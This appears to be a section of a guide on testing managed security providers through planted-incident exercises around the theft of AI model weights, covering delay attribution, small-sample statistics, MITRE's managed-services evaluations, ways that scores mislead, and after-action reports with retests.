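Scorers can check the escalation message for eight facts: when the activity began, what happened, which machine and account were involved, where the data went, whether it is still leaving, what the analyst has done, what nobody has checked yet, and what the customer must decide. The sample note in the Sunday-night handover would lose marks because it names neither the machine nor the account and doesn't ask the customer for a decision. Scorers should list false statements separately, since one false statement can do more damage than two missing facts.

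The Friday-night exercise has no harmless events, so a provider that raised the alarm about every transfer would score perfectly. The designers could add an approved transfer of a checkpoint between two data centres and see whether the analyst recognises it as approved. AV-Comparatives (2026), which tests security products, likewise includes harmless administrative work in its scenarios to count the false alarms each product raises.

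### Which delay belongs to whom?

A total response time shows whether the defenders were fast enough, but not who should change what. In the following invented example, a thief copies a 1 TB model at 1 Gbit/s, which takes 133 minutes, and the developer has no automatic block.

| Stage | Length | Minutes since the start | Copied by then | Who controls the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer begins, alert appears | 20 minutes | 20 | 150 GB | Customer for 14 minutes, because its servers send logs in batches; provider for 6, while its rule runs |
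| Analyst acknowledges the alert | 15 minutes | 35 | 263 GB | Provider |
| Analyst checks it and calls the customer | 40 minutes | 75 | 563 GB | Provider |
| Customer decides to disconnect the server | 55 minutes | 130 | 975 GB | Customer |
| Customer's engineer disconnects it | 10 minutes | 140 | The whole model | Customer |

The provider acknowledged alerts within the 15 minutes its contract required, and its monthly report would show full compliance. The thief still finished seven minutes before anyone cut the connection. The provider accounted for 61 of the 140 minutes of delay and the customer for 79, so replacing the provider would leave more than half the delay.

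Letting the analyst disconnect the server without asking would save the most time. If that also took ten minutes, the response would end at minute 85, with about 638 GB lost. The loss would still pass RAND's 100 GB threshold for a stolen model at minute 13, before the alert appeared, so only an automatic block could have kept it below the threshold.

The two companies may disagree about who is responsible for the 40 minutes. If the analyst spent 25 of them waiting for the customer to say whether the transfer was approved, the customer is responsible for those 25. Data collectors should therefore record when the analyst asked each question and when the customer answered. They should take these times from logs and phone records, because people under pressure remember times poorly, and check before the exercise that both companies' clocks are synchronised.

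### How much can ten events prove?

If a provider detects eight of ten planted events, it scores 80%, but its underlying detection rate could be quite different. The exact 95% interval, the range of rates reasonably consistent with that result, runs from about 44% to 97%. The lower limit is the rate at which eight or more detections would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which eight or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time.

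Imagine that the provider retrains its analysts and then detects all ten events in a second exercise. The lower limit is now the rate *p* that satisfies

$$p^{10} = 0.025$$

so *p* is about 69%, and the interval runs from there to 100%. The two intervals overlap heavily. The provider missed two events out of 20 across both exercises, and if nothing had really changed, both misses would fall in the first exercise about 24% of the time by chance. The second result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the training worked.

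The customer would learn more by planting one event a week. After a year, 40 detections out of 50 would give an interval of about 66% to 90% for the detection rate. To be 95% confident that the provider detects more than 90% of such events, the customer would need 29 detections in a row.

All these calculations assume the events are independent. Ten events on one night may mostly reflect the performance of one tired analyst, so it is better to spread them over different shifts. A customer should be reluctant to attach a financial penalty to a score of eight out of ten.

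Small samples are much more useful for finding faults than for comparing rates. If an analyst calls the number in the playbook and reaches someone who has left the company, that one test is enough to justify changing the number.

### MITRE's tests of managed security services

Few customers can run dozens of tests, but they can look at how a provider performed in an outside one. The best-known tests come from MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, staff imitate real hacking groups step by step. Most rounds test security products, but two, run by its subsidiary MITRE Engenuity, tested providers of managed security services, including the analysts who investigate alerts and write to customers.

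MITRE Engenuity (2022) published the results for 16 providers that November. Its team imitated OilRig, a group whose operations match the aims of the Iranian government. According to Red Canary, a participant, MITRE acted as a customer for a week and carried out a ten-step attack without disclosing the attacker or its methods beforehand. CrowdStrike reported 75 of the 76 techniques, more than any other provider, according to VentureBeat.

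There was demand for such a test. In a 2021 survey that MITRE Engenuity helped run, 68% of respondents used security services and 47% lacked confidence in the services' technology or people.

MITRE Engenuity (2024) tested 11 providers against two attackers: menuPass, which analysts link to China's Ministry of State Security, and an affiliate of the BlackCat ransomware group. The attack lasted five days and had 172 steps, but Sophos, a participant, says MITRE scored only the 43 it considered critical to the attack's success. A step counted as "reported" if the provider identified it and gave enough context. It also counted as "actionable" if the provider explained who did what, when, where and why.

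Providers had to turn off tools that might have blocked the attack, and they could not repair any damage. The results therefore show how well a provider finds and explains an intrusion, but not whether its analysts would disconnect the right server.

MITRE defined mean time to detect as the average time from an attack step to the first relevant email, as quoted in Palo Alto Networks (2024). It used emails because a provider can't alter their timestamps afterwards. By this definition, SentinelOne took 47 minutes. SentinelOne prefers to measure until its technology first notifies one of its own analysts, which gives 3.3 minutes. That figure isn't comparable with another provider's 24 minutes, which measures the time until a message was sent to the customer.

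The averages across all 11 providers come from Bitdefender's *Key Insights From the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations for Managed Services* (2024). The table shows them alongside figures that participants such as CrowdStrike and Field Effect (2026) chose to highlight.

| Provider | Steps reported | Steps reported with actionable detail | Mean time to first email | Emails sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
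| Average | 80% | 65% | 42 minutes | 130 |
| Bitdefender | 95% | 93% | 24 minutes | 54 |
| CrowdStrike | – | – | 4 minutes | – |
| Field Effect | – | 100% of the main steps | 11 minutes | – |
| Palo Alto Networks | – | – | About half the average | 37 |
| SentinelOne | 100% of the main steps | – | 47 minutes | – |
| Sophos | 84% | – | – | 24 |

Bitdefender says it had the highest score for actionable reports. CrowdStrike claims the "most actionable notifications", and Field Effect claims actionable detections for every step. All three claims could be right, because Bitdefender counted the 43 small steps, Field Effect counted the main steps, and CrowdStrike may have counted messages.

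MITRE doesn't publish a ranking that would settle such claims. Trifiletti explains in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* that the programme measures each product against real attackers' behaviour so that organisations can see which tools suit their own systems. A company with its own night shift might want a detailed email about every step, while one without might prefer a single phone call. However, Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that many practitioners struggle to interpret the results, partly because MITRE doesn't judge which outcomes are better.

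### Has a later round covered AI systems?

No published MITRE round appears to have included the theft of model weights, the poisoning of a model or an inference abuse campaign. MITRE (2025) added its first cloud attack to the product tests in December 2025. This is relevant to AI companies that keep weights in cloud storage, but the round didn't test an attack on a model. Field Effect announced in May 2026 that it would take part in that year's evaluations, and its description of them doesn't mention AI systems as targets.

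MITRE maintains a separate catalogue, ATLAS, of the ways attackers target AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE created it because traditional security models do not fully capture these attacks. A customer could use ATLAS to choose events for its own exercises.

The number of companies taking part in MITRE's product tests fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, when Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew (Poireault, 2026, *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*). MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, conceded that the team may have made the 2025 test too hard.

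Several companies have joined PIVOT, a new programme from the British testing company SE Labs, which plans to publish results in January 2027. The programme follows each attack to its end, so buyers can see whether a product stopped the attack or only detected it. SE Labs' chief executive cited the Hugging Face breach as a reason for the programme. The announced scenarios imitate hacking groups and include ransomware, malware and phishing, with no mention of tampered models.

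### How scores mislead, and what to do about it

**Announced tests.** Even in MITRE's tests of managed-service providers, the providers knew which customer to watch and in which week, though not what the attack would be. MITRE tells vendors more before its product tests. According to *EDR und XDR*, an article in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, it names the attacker months ahead and lets vendors adjust their products before and during the test. A customer can plant unannounced events at random times over several weeks and report those results separately from those of announced exercises.

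A provider can meet a 15-minute target by opening each alert and quickly closing it as harmless. SentinelOne argues that extremely short detection times should worry buyers, because they may mean that nobody investigated. SentinelOne has an interest in saying this, since its own time was slower than average, but the risk is real. The customer should measure the time to a correct verdict, and count a planted event as missed if the analyst closed it as harmless. The customer's engineers can also recheck a random sample of closed alerts. If 2% of the closed alerts were real attacks, a sample of 150 would include at least one about 95% of the time.

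**Scenarios written around existing rules.** In simulations by the security company Picus, the attack method greatly affected how often defences worked. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) reports that defences blocked simulated attacks using Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords, 94% of the time when it read one well-known part of a computer's memory, 17% when it read other parts, and 3% when it took passwords from the Windows registry. Picus sells such simulations, so the figures also advertise its product.

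The Friday-night exercise partly avoids this problem because its second transfer is too slow to trigger the rule. Someone who hasn't seen the detection rules should write part of each scenario, and the designers should try several ways of reaching the same goal.

**Providers that grade themselves.** A provider that chooses the events, keeps the records and calculates the score can hide a poor result without lying. The customer should keep the list of planted events and receive the raw logs and call times. The customer also has reasons to be biased, since it caused more than half the delay in the invented theft, so an outside scorer should settle disputes. SE Labs plans a similar outside check, in which analysts from Gartner and Forrester will examine its evidence before publication. The published results should also include failures. AV-Comparatives names the nine products that passed its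 2026 test but not those that failed.

An average score can hide a complete failure in one area, even when everyone is honest. IT-Administrator recalculated MITRE's 2025 product results, excluding vague alerts and those that appeared only after an adjustment. By this count, one product detected 23 of 28 steps in a conventional attack but none in an attack on cloud services and logins. Similarly, a provider that found all five planted weight thefts but none of five tampered models would average 50%. Each playbook therefore needs its own score.

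### Do exercises improve later responses?

It is hard to test whether exercises help in a real emergency, because major incidents are rare and can't be scheduled. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* examines the response to a mass-casualty terrorist attack that happened within two months of health exercises. The researchers knew of no other major preparation in between. Using several methods, including interviews, they found that responders thought the exercises had helped. Staff had fixed some basic problems before the attack, and some said this had saved lives. This evidence from a real emergency is valuable, but there was no comparable group without exercises, and people who have worked hard on an exercise may overestimate its benefits.

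Most other studies measure something easier. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* summarises earlier research in which health workers took tests before and after training, observers scored their skills with a checklist, and participants gave interviews. Preparedness improved, and a related study found improvements in teamwork and confidence. The summary gives no effect sizes, and better test scores don't show that the same people would do better in a disaster months later.

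Research on cybersecurity exercises has similar gaps. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda et al., 2024) reviewed the academic literature and found that most of the exercises described did not systematically collect data on what trainees learned. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers et al., 2026) examines what predicts a team's success within an exercise, which is a narrower question than whether the exercise improves a later response. Teachers who used the INJECT platform reported better engagement and faster feedback, based on students' comments and their own observations. The Stevens study did measure later performance in staged attacks, and novices improved, but only five people took part.

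The evidence for holding a debrief after an exercise is numerically stronger. In 2013, the psychologists Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples totalling 2,136 participants and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average compared with control groups. The effect size was 0.67 standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had a debrief did better than about 75% of those who had none. The samples came from many fields, so the gain for a security team could be larger or smaller, but skipping the debrief because everyone is tired would still be a mistake.

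A cautious organisation can rely on exercises to find faults without assuming that they improve how people respond, since that is unproven. It then has most to gain from fixing the faults, as the health responders did.

### The after-action report and the retest

The after-action report should begin with a timeline that both companies accept, then give the result for each measure with the number of events behind it. Writing "eight of ten" instead of "80%" shows readers how few events the result is based on. The report should separate what happened from the scorers' explanation of it, and should also record what worked, so that nobody later removes it by accident.

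The Coalition for Secure AI wants these reviews to be blameless and to produce measurable actions, with owners, deadlines and someone tracking them until they are complete. In a blameless report, reviewers would write that the analyst spent 40 minutes looking for a list of approved transfers, and ask why the alert didn't include it. An analyst who expects punishment has a reason to hide that detail. The customer can still enforce its contract if the provider repeatedly fails to make agreed changes.

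The invented 140-minute response would lead to at least four actions:

| Finding | Action | Owner | Due | Proof that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing stopped the transfer automatically | Block unapproved transfers above 20 GB in ten minutes | Customer's network engineer | 14 days | The network stops a dummy transfer at 1 Gbit/s within three minutes |
| Logs took 14 minutes to reach the provider | Send them continuously | Customer's security engineer | 30 days | A planted log entry arrives within one minute |
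| The analyst took 40 minutes to call | Put approved transfers in the alert and limit the check to ten minutes | Provider's SOC manager | 30 days | Analysts on three different shifts call in time |
| The customer took 55 minutes to decide | Let the analyst disconnect build servers without asking | Incident commander | 14 days | An analyst disconnects a test server without waiting for permission |

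An action should count as closed only when it passes its test. An engineer may mark "send logs continuously" as complete after changing a setting that a later software update reverses. If a team reports completing nine of 12 actions but only four have passed their tests, the score is four.

The report describes the customer's weaknesses, so the customer should store it as carefully as other sensitive security records. The provider needs to see the parts about its own work, and executives need to see the actions that require money or authority.

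Waiting about three months before the retest gives people time to make the changes and forget the details. The retest should use the same measures and stage definitions, but a different server, file size and shift, because analysts may otherwise remember the answer. If an action fails the retest, its owner reopens it, finds out why the first fix failed and sets a new date.
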